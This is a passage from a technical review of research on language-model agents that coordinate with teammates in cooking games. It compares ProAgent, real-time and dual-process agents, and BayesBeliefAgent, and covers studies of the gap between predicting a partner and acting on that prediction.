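| Asymmetric Advantages, Player 0 | 228.7 | 201.3 | 256.7 | 187.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, Player 1 | 229.8 | 184.0 | 228.3 | 190.0 |
| Coordination Ring, Player 0 | 175.3 | 168.8 | 151.0 | 152.0 |
| Coordination Ring, Player 1 | 183.0 | 159.3 | 143.3 | 144.0 |
| Forced Coordination, Player 0 | 49.7 | 44.7 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
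| Forced Coordination, Player 1 | 31.0 | 61.7 | 33.3 | 61.3 |
| Counter Circuit, Player 0 | 126.3 | 95.5 | 108.3 | 85.0 |
| Counter Circuit, Player 1 | 128.5 | 100.8 | 106.0 | 86.3 |

*Average points per episode. The 2023 columns come from Zhang and colleagues, the 2026 columns from Zhang, Liang and colleagues.*

In both years, ProAgent won by large margins in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. It was about level with the best trained agent in Cramped Room both times, and its lead in Coordination Ring disappeared in the rerun.

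As Player 1 in Forced Coordination, ProAgent scored about half as much as the best trained agent (31 ± 33.9 against 61.7 ± 46 in 2023). The spread is so wide that one such result could be chance, but the rerun found nearly the same gap, and two other language-model agents in it scored 34.5 and 35.6 in the same role. The weakness therefore seems to affect this type of agent in general. It is serious for a proactive teammate because this layout depends most on handovers.

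ProAgent's wins could have several explanations other than insight into its teammate. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents use only the top pot. ProAgent receives a text description of what is in every pot, so it doesn't have this habit. When players get in each other's way, its controller finds a detour without calling the language model. Either advantage could help ProAgent in positions that trained agents have never encountered.

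Zhang and colleagues also describe play that looks like proactive help. While one soup was cooking and the second pot was one onion short, ProAgent added the onion and then fetched a plate to have ready when the first soup finished. This was good planning, but it required ProAgent to predict when the soup would be done, not what the other cook would do.

### How much the prediction contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the model's answer mattered by removing them one at a time in Cramped Room. ProAgent scored 204 with both the analysis and the predicted intention, 184 with only the analysis, and 100 when the model chose a skill directly. Each soup earns 20 points, so the analysis added about four soups per episode and the prediction added about one.

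A difference of 20 points, or one soup, in one layout is weak evidence about whether prediction helps. Even self-play agents do well with unfamiliar partners in Cramped Room, which leaves little to gain from predicting a partner. Prediction might help more in Forced Coordination. The experiment also never tested prediction without analysis, so the 20 points measure only what prediction adds once the model has already described the scene.

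The main scores have another weakness as evidence for prediction. In the version of the paper hosted by the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, Zhang and colleagues write that the main experiments used prompts with an analysis but no stated intention, and retrieved only the latest decision from memory. If so, the 2023 scores in the table come from an agent that did not state a prediction about its teammate, and so had none to correct. The analysis could still mention the teammate, because the template for worked examples includes guesses about what both players will do. But the main results are mostly evidence for describing the kitchen carefully before acting.

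The same detail gives a rough idea of how noisy the ablation is. An agent with analysis-only prompts scored 184 in the ablation but 197.3 and 194.2 in the main Cramped Room tests. These differences, which came from a different mix of partners or from chance, are at least half as large as the change from adding the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues did not report how often ProAgent's predictions were right, so the 20 points could come from accurate predictions that the agent used poorly, or from poor predictions that still prompted the model to reason about who should do what. Goel and colleagues measured accuracy separately in their 2026 retest. Trained agents outscored ProAgent in most settings of that retest.

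When Zhang and colleagues removed the Verificator, which checks the plan, the success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. Much of ProAgent's competence comes from knowledge that people wrote down in advance: the skills, their preconditions, the translation into sentences and the routine that finds a path. A trained agent has to learn the equivalent from rewards. ProAgent avoids that training, but someone has to write the material again for a new task.

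### Recorded people and live ones

Zhang and colleagues tested ProAgent with five networks that imitate recorded human play (behaviour cloning), not with live human partners. With these partners, ProAgent beat the trained agents in four of the five layouts, and its average lead over the best earlier method was more than 10%. Swapping the starting positions made little difference to ProAgent but a large difference to the trained agents.

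A partner that imitates recorded human play is a reasonable first test because it makes human-like choices and mistakes. But the people in the recordings were responding to the partners they had at the time. A live player who notices that Alice always fetches the onions can leave them to her, and may start fetching them again if she stops.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a kitchen where two players must choose the same one of three salads without talking. If each player switches to the salad the other prepared last time, they can keep choosing different ones. An agent that treats the person's habits as fixed may cause the changes it is trying to follow. Biswas and colleagues first trained partners that adapt, then trained an agent to play with them. In a study with 25 people, this agent succeeded more often than agents trained with other methods, and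 people found it more responsive. ProAgent's belief correction can track a teammate who changes, but it has no step for predicting how the teammate will respond to ProAgent.

### Acting while the clock runs

Human players also expect a partner to keep up. The standard kitchen game can pause at each step until the language model finishes writing, but a person keeps playing. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) use a version in which players act about three times a second. Orders have deadlines, cooks have to chop and mix ingredients, and a pot left too long can catch fire. The players can also talk to each other.

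The agent has three components. A large language model, the Slow Mind, interprets what the person says and replies. A smaller model, the Fast Mind, chooses skills such as "chop lettuce", and a scripted Executor turns each skill into moves. Both models receive the person's instructions at the same time. The Fast Mind acts on the original words until the Slow Mind has interpreted them, then uses the interpretation instead.

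Suppose the person asks for some chopped tomatoes and later adds "one more". The second request depends on the first, so the Slow Mind uses the history to interpret it as a request for another chopped tomato. It also checks regularly whether the agent has completed the request. Without this check, an agent with only the Fast Mind and the Executor kept making a requested soup after its order was gone.

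The Fast Mind also balances the person's request against the team's score. It rates each skill a in state s by

log U(a|s) ∝ log P(a|s) + αV(a|s)

where P is the probability that the small model gives to the skill, and V is a hand-written value for how much the skill helps to fill orders. The weight α is smaller while a request is outstanding and larger once the agent has completed it. So the person's wishes count for more until the agent has dealt with them, and then the orders take over again.

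After a command, the full agent chose a skill in 1.07 seconds on average. The version without the Slow Mind took 2.30 seconds, and the version without the Fast Mind took 4.16 seconds and often overcooked the food. When Liu and colleagues removed the Executor, leaving the small model to pick every move, the agent got stuck and missed every order. This result supports the suspicion that hand-written controllers account for much of what these agents can do.

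Liu and colleagues then tested the agent with 60 volunteers, 15 on each of four maps. It scored about 25% more than the version without the Slow Mind on two maps, 65% more on a faster one, and 74% more on a map that separates the players so that neither can finish an order alone. They did not compare it with ProAgent or any trained agent.

The agent infers intentions from speech rather than from watching its teammate. The hint "the soup order is about to timeout" requires the same kind of inference as the question about steaks in Perrault and Allen's shop, because the speaker doesn't state the request. If the person says nothing, the agent keeps filling orders, but it has no component that predicts what the person will do. *DPMT* (2025) uses three of the same maps for a real-time agent that has a theory-of-mind component.

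### A second estimate of what prediction is worth

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, built an agent that infers intentions from behaviour and still acts in real time. A finite-state machine, a set of rules for what to do in each situation, controls the agent at each quarter-second time step without waiting for the language model. In the background, the model reviews the game so far, writes down inferences about the partner's habits and plans, and uses them to change some of the machine's rules.

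This arrangement makes slow reasoning usable. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored −43 and contributed nothing to the team's orders in a common agent design that alternates reasoning and acting. It scored 55 as the background model in the new design. But the finite-state machine also plays well. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models play alone and choose every skill, all of them did worse than the machine did without a model.

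Running the agent without its theory-of-mind module gives a second estimate of the value of predicting a partner. The partners in the first test were three simple programs that each did only one job, such as preparing lettuce. Across 17 models and settings, the module raised the average score from 44.2 to 46.6, with standard errors above 6, and lowered it in seven cases. One of these was o3-mini at its highest setting, which scored 66 without the module. Two standard agent designs averaged only 12 and 15, so nearly all of the improvement over them came from separating fast action from slow reasoning.

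The module may help more with human partners. In 68 valid sessions with university students, with the agent running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, it raised the average from 103.2 to 111.5 on one map and from 152.0 to 160.6 on the other. The paper describes this as a significant improvement, but the standard errors are between 5 and 8 points. Each student played with every version of the agent, so comparing each student's own results might be more precise than those errors suggest.

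On the first map, the students ranked the agent with the module for understanding teammates highest for cooperation and as the partner they liked best. On the second, they ranked the version without the module first on both counts, although it scored lower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that people like a partner that does more of the work. The version without the module did slightly more, at 62% compared with 59%.

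### Moving the reasoning out of the game

Another way to save time is to do the reasoning before play. The agent that Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested alongside ProAgent in 2026 uses a language model to write two sets of if-then rules. One set predicts the teammate's next skill, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's own. The agent plays practice games with these rules, and a log records whether each prediction was correct. The model then tries to identify the rule that caused a failure and rewrites it. The new rules replace the old ones only if they score at least as well.

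This procedure also corrects beliefs, but between games. It corrects the rule that generates the predictions, whereas ProAgent corrects only its record of one prediction. The finished rules run without the language model, which reduced queries by 77.7% and the delay during play by 97.1%.

The reported 35.4% gain in reward is relative to the average of all the baselines, some of which are weak. The gain over ProAgent is about 8%, averaged over the five layouts and both roles. One disadvantage is that, unlike ProAgent, the agent needs practice games with a partner before it can play.

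Rules written as code can cause failures that reassessing the kitchen would avoid. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes programs that a language model wrote for the kitchen. One agent was holding an onion while every pot was occupied, and it stood still instead of putting the onion down and fetching a plate for the finished soup. In another case, one version of the program added the onion before serving the soup and a second version did the reverse, so the agent kept switching between the two jobs.

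A more recent approach lets a single model reason and act at the same time. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a model playing the shooting game *Doom* plans in the background while choosing an action for each frame it sees. In two scenarios, it reacted much faster than the same model did when it alternated between thinking and acting, and it kept the benefits of reasoning. Neither scenario includes a teammate, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can work out what a partner intends quickly enough to help.

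## Experiments on the gap between predicting a partner and adapting to it

A kitchen score reflects both how well an agent predicts its teammate and how well it acts on that prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) measured the two abilities separately. They define literal theory of mind as predicting correctly what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind as choosing one's own actions well in response to that agent. Tests for people usually measure only prediction, on the assumption that people act on what they expect. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this about language models.

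### Predicting rock without playing paper

Literal theory of mind has a loss, which compares the partner's actions a over T steps with the predicted actions â:

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here φ can summarise the actions, for example by turning single actions into skills or intentions, and D measures distance. In the experiments, φ leaves the actions unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

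Functional theory of mind has a regret, which adds up how far the agent's reward r falls short of the reward r* from the best possible way of playing with this partner:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Dividing by T gives the points lost per round.

Riemer and colleagues started with Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is always paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who picks moves at random averages 0, so its regret, the difference between the best reply's score and its own, is 1 point per round.

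In rock-paper-scissors, LLaMA-2 70B Chat, a model from 2023, correctly predicted 92.1% of its opponent's moves. It still fell an average of 0.857 points per round short of a win, only a little better than random play. Riemer and colleagues calculated that the shortfall would have been 0.119 points if the model had always played the best reply to its own predictions. If the opponent plays rock and the model wrongly expects scissors, the model replies with rock and ties, 1 point short of a win. If it wrongly expects paper, it replies with scissors and loses, 2 points short. If both errors are equally common, a wrong prediction leaves the model 1.5 points short on average, and 7.9% of 1.5 is 0.119.

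| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

*Results against an opponent that repeats one move, from Riemer and colleagues.*

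The simple learning program only keeps tables of past moves and rewards, yet it played far better than LLaMA-2 or Mixtral. These older models mostly chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a strategy no opponent can exploit, and it is sensible against a skilled opponent whose habits are unknown. It makes little sense against an opponent who has played rock fifty times in a row, and even less with a teammate who isn't trying to exploit anyone. Mixtral also failed to adapt in a cooperative game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. It predicted 97.3% of its partner's moves but lost 2.055 points per round, when it would have lost only 0.216 by acting on its predictions.

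The models made their predictions in response to a separate prompt, so a natural fix is to show them the prediction before they choose. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had found in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 learned to take turns in the cooperative game only when it first predicted the other player's move. Showing the prediction helped less with the models that Riemer and colleagues tested. Mixtral still lost 0.643 points per round of Rock, Paper, Scissors when its prompt included predictions that were right 92% of the time.

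They then told LLaMA-3 70B the opponent's actual next move, so it had nothing to infer. It still lost 0.238 points per round, or 0.153 when they also told it to maximise its reward. Removing the payoff table from that second prompt reduced the loss to 0.103. The model seems to have had trouble reasoning over a long prompt, which may partly explain why it appeared not to adapt.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a small model trained to reason before answering, played slightly better than the learning program although it predicted only 63.7% of moves. An agent can therefore play well without being able to state accurate predictions when asked. But the model's skill did not extend to a Rock, Paper, Scissors opponent that responded to its moves in a tit-for-tat style. It lost 0.906 points per round against that opponent, compared with 0.224 for the learning program.

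### Which link fails in newer models

Most of these models are now several generations old, and current ones no longer fail so badly at the same game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers had frontier models play Rock, Paper, Scissors against 15 bots, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each. Some bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own previous move or their opponent's. Without any extra software, the models won more often than people did, and against more complex bots. The researchers disclose that their own company develops one of the models tested, Google's Gemini.

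Partners that learn are harder to predict. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The seeker wins if both players choose the same place; otherwise the hider wins. The model played against programs that predicted its next choice and changed their own accordingly. The researchers could inspect these programs, so they knew at each moment what the opponent predicted about the model and how likely the opponent was to choose each place.

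When GPT-5.4 relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, it chose the better place in 36 of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied the correct belief, it did so in 52. Beliefs shuffled between decisions did not bring the same improvement, so the model was using what the supplied beliefs said about the opponent. In a separate test, the model's estimates had a larger average error than a constant guess of 50%. GPT-5.4 could use an accurate estimate of its opponent's belief but often couldn't produce one. The 54 decisions come from only six recorded matches, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

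Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found almost the reverse in three smaller models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played two-action games against opponents who chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's internal activity as it chose its action. The best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, although its internal activity contained almost all the information it needed to achieve the rest.

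The two results probably differ because of the opponents. A model can predict an opponent with fixed probabilities by counting its moves, and Sobotka and colleagues found that a simple predictor trained on the visible history did nearly as well as their probe. The hide-and-seek opponents revise their play as they learn, so counting their moves is misleading. A kitchen partner falls between these two kinds of opponent, since it keeps to one skill for several steps and then switches. The models in the two studies also differ in age and ability, and nobody has run both tests on the same models.

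In most of the iterated games in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), models acted better when they had correct beliefs about the opponent. Against a tit-for-tat player, the model held a wrong belief at the end of almost half the rounds. When its belief was right, it learned to cooperate in return. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some models act reasonably once they understand whom they are playing with.

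The gap looks much wider in tasks that require more than a single choice between two options. *EnactToM* (2026) tests embodied agents, which act in a simulated physical space, and separately asks them what the other agents believe. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly in an average run but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 answered 52.5% correctly and completed 5.0%. None of the seven frontier models completed any hard task reliably across repeated runs. These figures overstate how often models fail to act on correct beliefs, because a model that uses its beliefs perfectly can still fail at planning or movement.

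*DialToM* (2026), by Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, uses "functional" differently, for a task in which a model reads a description of a speaker's mental state and picks the continuation of the conversation that fits it. Most of the 14 models identified mental states correctly at least 80% of the time, but when picking continuations they scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83% on the continuations. Both tasks are literal by Riemer and colleagues' definitions, because the model never chooses an action of its own.

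Asking a newer model to write down a prediction before acting also has mixed effects. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 first state the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply. The model gained 9 points per 50-round match as the hider against an opponent that modelled its learning, and 1.7 as the seeker, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-32B lost about 27 points as the seeker and 32 as the hider when it used a similar format against a much simpler opponent, although differences between the runs make that comparison rough.

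### Interrupting a skill when the partner changes course

Unlike a Rock, Paper, Scissors player, who makes a new choice every round, a kitchen agent commits to a skill for many steps, so it can fail in a different way. It may notice that its teammate has turned back for an onion but keep fetching one itself, because it chose that skill before the teammate turned. Goel and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the share of decisions in which an agent reads its partner correctly but still picks or continues an action that does not fit.

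To reduce this gap, they built BayesBeliefAgent, the agent whose partner tracking was the earlier example of Bayes' rule. It also has a rule for dropping a skill before it is finished. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the partner skill that was most probable before the latest move, and multiplies together the probabilities of the partner's recent moves under that skill, going back at most ten steps.
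2. If the product is below 0.04, the agent treats the moves as a contradiction.
3. It checks four gates. The old estimate must have named the same skill for three updates and given it a probability of at least 0.65, the agent must be in the middle of a skill of its own, and a six-step cooldown since the last interruption must have ended.
4. It updates the probabilities with the latest move.
5. If there was a contradiction and every gate is open, it drops its skill and asks the language model for another, with the updated probabilities in the prompt.

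In the earlier example with two skills, a step towards the plates has a probability of 0.8 under "fetch plate" and 0.2 under "fetch onion". The teammate takes two steps towards the plates, so the agent is 94% sure of "fetch plate" and sets off to get the onion. Then the teammate turns round. After one step away from the plates, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, which is too high to count as a contradiction. After a second, it is 0.0256, which is low enough. Before that second step, "fetch plate" still had a probability of 0.80 and had led for three updates, so the gates are open and the agent interrupts itself.

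The agent tests each move against its old estimate before updating that estimate. If it updated first, a very surprising move could make "fetch onion" the leading skill, and the same move would then look normal. Testing first catches the change as it happens, but the agent may then replan before it knows what its partner is now doing. In the example, the update after the fourth step brings the two skills back to 0.5 each. For such cases, the prompt includes an instruction to choose based on what the kitchen needs rather than wait.

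Multiplying probabilities can cause false alarms because the product shrinks as the window gets longer. Suppose a teammate takes eight steps towards the plates and one step aside. The evidence favours "fetch plate" by more than 16,000 to one, but the product is 0.034, which counts as a contradiction. Comparing the leading skill with its rivals would avoid this. The agent interrupted itself only a few times in most 2,400-step episodes, so either its real probabilities must differ from those in the example or the gates must stop many false alarms.

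### The retest of ProAgent

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a burrito kitchen based on Overcooked-AI, where players prepare steak or mushrooms, boil rice, wash plates and assemble burritos. They used three layouts: an open room, a ring, and a version of Forced Coordination. The partners were 12 agents trained by reinforcement learning, in three groups of four. Within each group, extra rewards and penalties gave the partners different preferences for certain tasks. These tasks were plating food and washing plates in Group 1, cooking rice and chopping in Group 2, and fetching mushrooms and rice in Group 3. GPT-4o chose the skills in the main tests and GPT-5.2 in a second set, and neither model was consistently better.

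In the open layout, BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent identified the partner's skill about equally often (79% and 78%), but BayesBeliefAgent had a smaller belief-action gap (0.20 against 0.41). Within three steps of a contradiction, BayesBeliefAgent had switched to a fitting skill in 66% of cases, compared with 39% for ProAgent. BayesBeliefAgent also duplicated its partner's work half as often. The two agents' belief-action gaps were closer in the ring (0.28 and 0.38) and closest in Forced Coordination (0.42 and 0.47).

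Goel and colleagues measure how often an agent predicts its partner correctly but fails to use the prediction, both as a share of correct predictions and as a share of all decisions. In the open layout, ProAgent failed to use about 53% of its correct predictions and BayesBeliefAgent about 25%. As a share of all decisions, the figures are 41% and 20%. BayesBeliefAgent's gap is roughly half of ProAgent's on both measures.

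The agent with the gap of 0.41 may not have been ProAgent. An appendix table splits the same results by partner group, and its caption labels the comparison rows as a version of BayesBeliefAgent that cannot interrupt itself. Another table compares the full agent with that version, and its differences in the gap exactly match those in the partner-group table in all seven settings. The ProAgent prompt in the appendix also tells the model to think silently and output a single action, so ProAgent would not have stated a prediction to score.

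If the rows do belong to the version without interruption, the nearly equal accuracy is unsurprising, because both agents would track the partner with the same code. The experiment would then be a cleaner test of interruption, since nothing else would differ between the agents, but it would provide no evidence about ProAgent's gap.

Goel and colleagues also describe ProAgent as lacking online belief revision. ProAgent's design includes a step that corrects wrong predictions, so this description is inaccurate. A narrower claim is true of the version in the retest, which made a new plan when a skill finished, became impossible or ran out of time, but never because its teammate had changed course.

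The measure of what "fits" has problems too. Goel and colleagues wrote a fixed table of which jobs complement each job the partner might be doing, and it ignores the layout and the state of the kitchen. Serving counts as complementary only while the partner is assembling a burrito, so an agent that delivers a finished burrito while its partner chops steak adds to the gap. Passing an item to the partner never counts as complementary. This probably makes both agents look worse than they were in Forced Coordination, where the players depend on handovers.

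Team scores do not depend on that table. With GPT-4o in the open layout, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,533 points with Group 1 partners and 1,420 with Group 3 partners, compared with 732 and 549 for ProAgent. With Group 2 partners, ProAgent scored higher, 388 to 337, contrary to the paper's claim that BayesBeliefAgent did better in every layout. Scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 410 around the average of 1,533.

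Interruption alone accounts for only part of the lead. Adding it to an otherwise identical agent raised the score by 343 points with Group 1 and 310 with Group 3 in the open layout. In the other five comparisons, the 95% interval for the change included zero. With Group 3 partners in the ring, an agent with no estimate of its partner averaged 607 points and the full agent averaged 506, but the first agent's results varied so widely (a standard deviation of 582) that the difference may be due to chance.

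Goel and colleagues also tried simpler rules for interrupting a skill. They used the same language model with each rule and gave it the same information about the partner.

| When the agent interrupts its skill | Open, Group 1 | Open, Group 2 | Ring, Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts the estimate | 1,533 (2.0) | 337 (1.8) | 663 (1.6) |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 (43) | 515 (15) | 695 (66.9) |
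| The partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,510 (169) | 304 (50.4) | 629 (107.1) |
| A second language model recommends it | 1,480 (119) | 403 (34) | 721 (97.1) |

*Average points per episode, with replans per episode in brackets, from Goel and colleagues.*

The simpler rules score about as well in the first column and sometimes better in the other two. BayesBeliefAgent's advantage is that it reaches similar scores with far fewer calls to the language model, which is useful in real-time play, but the kitchen in this experiment has no penalty for delay.

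The agent's settings may also suit the test rather well. Goel and colleagues varied four of them, including the contradiction threshold and the required confidence, with Group 1 partners in the open layout, where the agent had its highest score. The default value of each setting scored best. The alternatives scored between 1,450 and 1,495, so the choice made little difference compared with the spread between runs.

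Trained agents still perform better overall than language-model agents. Goel and colleagues included two, GAMMA and TALENTS, which learn from a wide range of simulated partners. TALENTS also estimates during play which type of partner it has. At least one of the two beat both versions of BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine settings. In Forced Coordination, no language-model agent averaged more than 45 points. Goel and colleagues conclude that the language model's choice of skills is now the main bottleneck. Interrupting a poor skill quickly does little good if the model then picks another poor one.

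BayesBeliefAgent's large lead in the open layout may depend on having partners with strong preferences, which give an agent more to notice and react to. When Goel and colleagues paired the agents with each other and with the two trained agents, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,067 points in that layout and ProAgent 1,044. In the ring, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,034 and ProAgent 399. No people took part in the experiments.

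### Hypotheses and plans in words

BayesBeliefAgent can recognise only the skills on its list. Hypothetical Minds, which Cross, Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead has a language model write hypotheses about the other player. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) gives examples from Rock, Paper, Scissors, including that the opponent was cycling through paper, rock and scissors with occasional deviations towards scissors, and that it was countering the agent's last move. Nobody had to list these strategies in advance, so the agent could in principle discover that its partner is washing a dish.

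The agent then tests each hypothesis by its predictions. In the version that Goel and colleagues adapted for their kitchen, each hypothesis has a reliability score v. After the agent has seen what the partner did, it changes the score by this rule:

v ← v + 0.3(outcome − v)

The outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A hypothesis with a starting score of 0 rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 over four correct predictions in a row. Once a score passes 0.7, the agent stops writing new hypotheses and uses the best one to plan. A single wrong prediction would lower the score from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent would start writing new hypotheses again.

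These scores measure recent success, not probability, so a rule for when to act cannot use them directly. A vague hypothesis such as "the partner does whatever is needed" could score well, because a separate call to the language model judges whether the prediction matched the partner's actions. Each decision can require four calls. The planning model receives the best hypothesis only as text, along with advice to avoid duplicating the partner's work, so its plan need not follow the hypothesis.

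In the burrito kitchen, the adapted agent scored lower than BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o in eight of the nine settings and about the same as ProAgent. The original agent was built for Melting Pot, a different set of games, so these scores may reflect the adaptation as much as the method.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying and colleagues connect inference to action more tightly in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). Their assistant watches a person act and receives an instruction that may be ambiguous. It assumes the person has a plan in mind for both of them and that the instruction describes part of it. For each possible goal and plan, the assistant estimates how likely the person would be to act as they did, and a language model estimates how likely they would be to give that instruction.

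In the plate and onion example, suppose the teammate takes one step towards the plates, which makes "fetch plate" 80% likely, and then says "can you get the last one?" without naming the object. If a cook fetching a plate would be three times as likely to say this as a cook fetching an onion, the probability of "fetch plate" rises to 92%.

The assistant then chooses the action with the best expected result across all the goals it still considers possible. Suppose that fetching an onion saves the team ten steps if the teammate is getting the plate and nothing if the teammate is also getting an onion, while clearing a counter saves six steps either way. If the assistant assigns 80% to "fetch plate", fetching the onion saves eight steps on average, so it should do that. At 50%, fetching the onion saves only five, so it should clear the counter. BayesBeliefAgent's language model faces that 50%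 case after the interruption in the earlier example, and the method does not guarantee that it will choose the action that helps either way.

The assistant calculates its actions directly from its beliefs about the partner, so it has no separate planning step that could ignore a correct inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that it inferred goals more accurately and helped more than GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and that its judgments were close to those of human raters. However, someone must supply a formal model of the task and a set of possible goals, and the assistant must be able to compute plans for those goals. Omitting the partner's actual goal from the set is as serious a problem here as in the theory of assistance games, and the assistant will act on its beliefs even when they are wrong.

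## Experiments with agents that anticipate each other or exchange messages

An agent can act perfectly on its beliefs and still fail with a partner like itself. When two people meet on the north side of a narrow corridor, each may expect the other to stay put, so both step to the south side and block each other again. Both predictions were wrong because neither person allowed for the other reasoning in exactly the same way.

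Theory-of-mind order is how many levels deep an agent reasons about a partner who may be reasoning about it. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, compared agents of orders 0, 1 and 2. After two of these agents have blocked each other on the north side of the corridor, they would reason as follows:

- An order-0 agent makes no prediction. It treats its partner as part of the surroundings, like a chair on the north side, and steps south.
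- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner has order 0 and will step south, so it stays north.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner has order 1 and will stay north, so it steps south.

The two people in the corridor reasoned like order-2 agents. Two order-1 agents fail in the opposite way, because each waits for the other to move. Two agents get past each other when only one of them moves, which happens when their orders differ by one. Mu and colleagues call these orders aligned. Equal orders are mismatched. Orders 0 and 2 are also mismatched, because both agents step south. Deeper reasoning about a partner is therefore not always better, since an order-1 agent gets past an order-0 partner but an order-2 agent does not.

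### Matched and mismatched pairs

Mu and colleagues built agents of each order from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Their first test works like the corridor. Two agents choose A or B at the same time, and earn 5 points if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. There are 15 rounds, so the maximum is 75 points. Every game starts from a failed round, because otherwise about half the pairs would succeed by luck at the start and then never change their choices. In one version, each agent sees only its partner's last choice, and in the other, it sees how often its partner has chosen each option.

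In two grid tasks, each agent has to reach its own goal square without bumping into the other. The second grid is so narrow that one agent must first back away from its goal to let the other through. The last test is a version of the Cramped Room kitchen with all the equipment arranged symmetrically.

| Task | Mismatched pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice game, last choice visible (points out of 75) | 0 | 75 |
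| Choice game, running counts visible (points out of 75) | 0 to 22 | 75 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 23 to 30 | 6 |
| Second grid (steps, limit 30) | 30 | 7 to 8 |
| Kitchen (steps, limit 100) | 84 to 100 | 44 to 51 |

*Range of averages across pairs, from Mu and colleagues. Failed runs count as the step limit.*

The scores of 0 and 75 follow almost directly from the definitions. A mismatched pair makes the same choice in every round, so the game mainly confirms that the model can carry out the reasoning its designers assigned it. The kitchen is better evidence because the definitions do not determine what two cooks will do there. However, Mu and colleagues made the kitchen symmetrical to make coordination harder. In an ordinary kitchen, one cook is often nearer the pot, which may be enough to settle who goes first.

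### Estimating a partner's order

A new partner's order is unknown, so Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent models three hypothetical partners, one of each order. Before every move, it predicts what each would do, picks one prediction and chooses an action that fits it. It then observes the partner's real move and records which predictions were wrong.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing which hypothetical partner's prediction to use. Follow-the-Leader chooses the partner with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge gives each partner a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after each mistake, and picks a partner at random in proportion to the weights. If the order-1 partner has been wrong twice and the other two never, the weights are 1, 0.14 and 1, so the agent uses the order-1 prediction 6% of the time. Bayes' rule would update the weights in the same way if each hypothetical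 partner were 2.7 times as likely to make its predicted move as any other given move.

In one pair of kitchen games, the agent could not infer its partner's order from the first four steps, because order-0 and order-1 partners behaved alike. At step 5, both cooks wanted to approach the pot. The order-0 partner walked into the agent's path, while the order-1 partner expected the agent to move and stood still. At the next step, the agent gave way to the order-0 partner but went ahead when playing with the order-1 partner.

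With partners of a fixed order, the adaptive agent did about as well as an agent whose order already matched. In the choice game, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with order 1 because it lost one round. But two copies of it playing together scored 0. If both begin by assuming the other has order 0, each expects the other to switch, so both stay. The prediction for order 1 was the most accurate, so in the next round each expects the other to stay, and both switch. The predictions for every order have then been wrong once, and the cycle starts again.

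Hedge avoids this problem because two copies that pick at random will eventually pick differently. It scored 68 when paired with a copy of itself. With partners of orders 0 and 2, it scored about two points less than Follow-the-Leader.

Mu and colleagues also paired different types of kitchen agent, including a simple planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of a fixed order. The trained agent also averaged 49, so adapting to a partner's order gave no clear advantage over ordinary training in this experiment.

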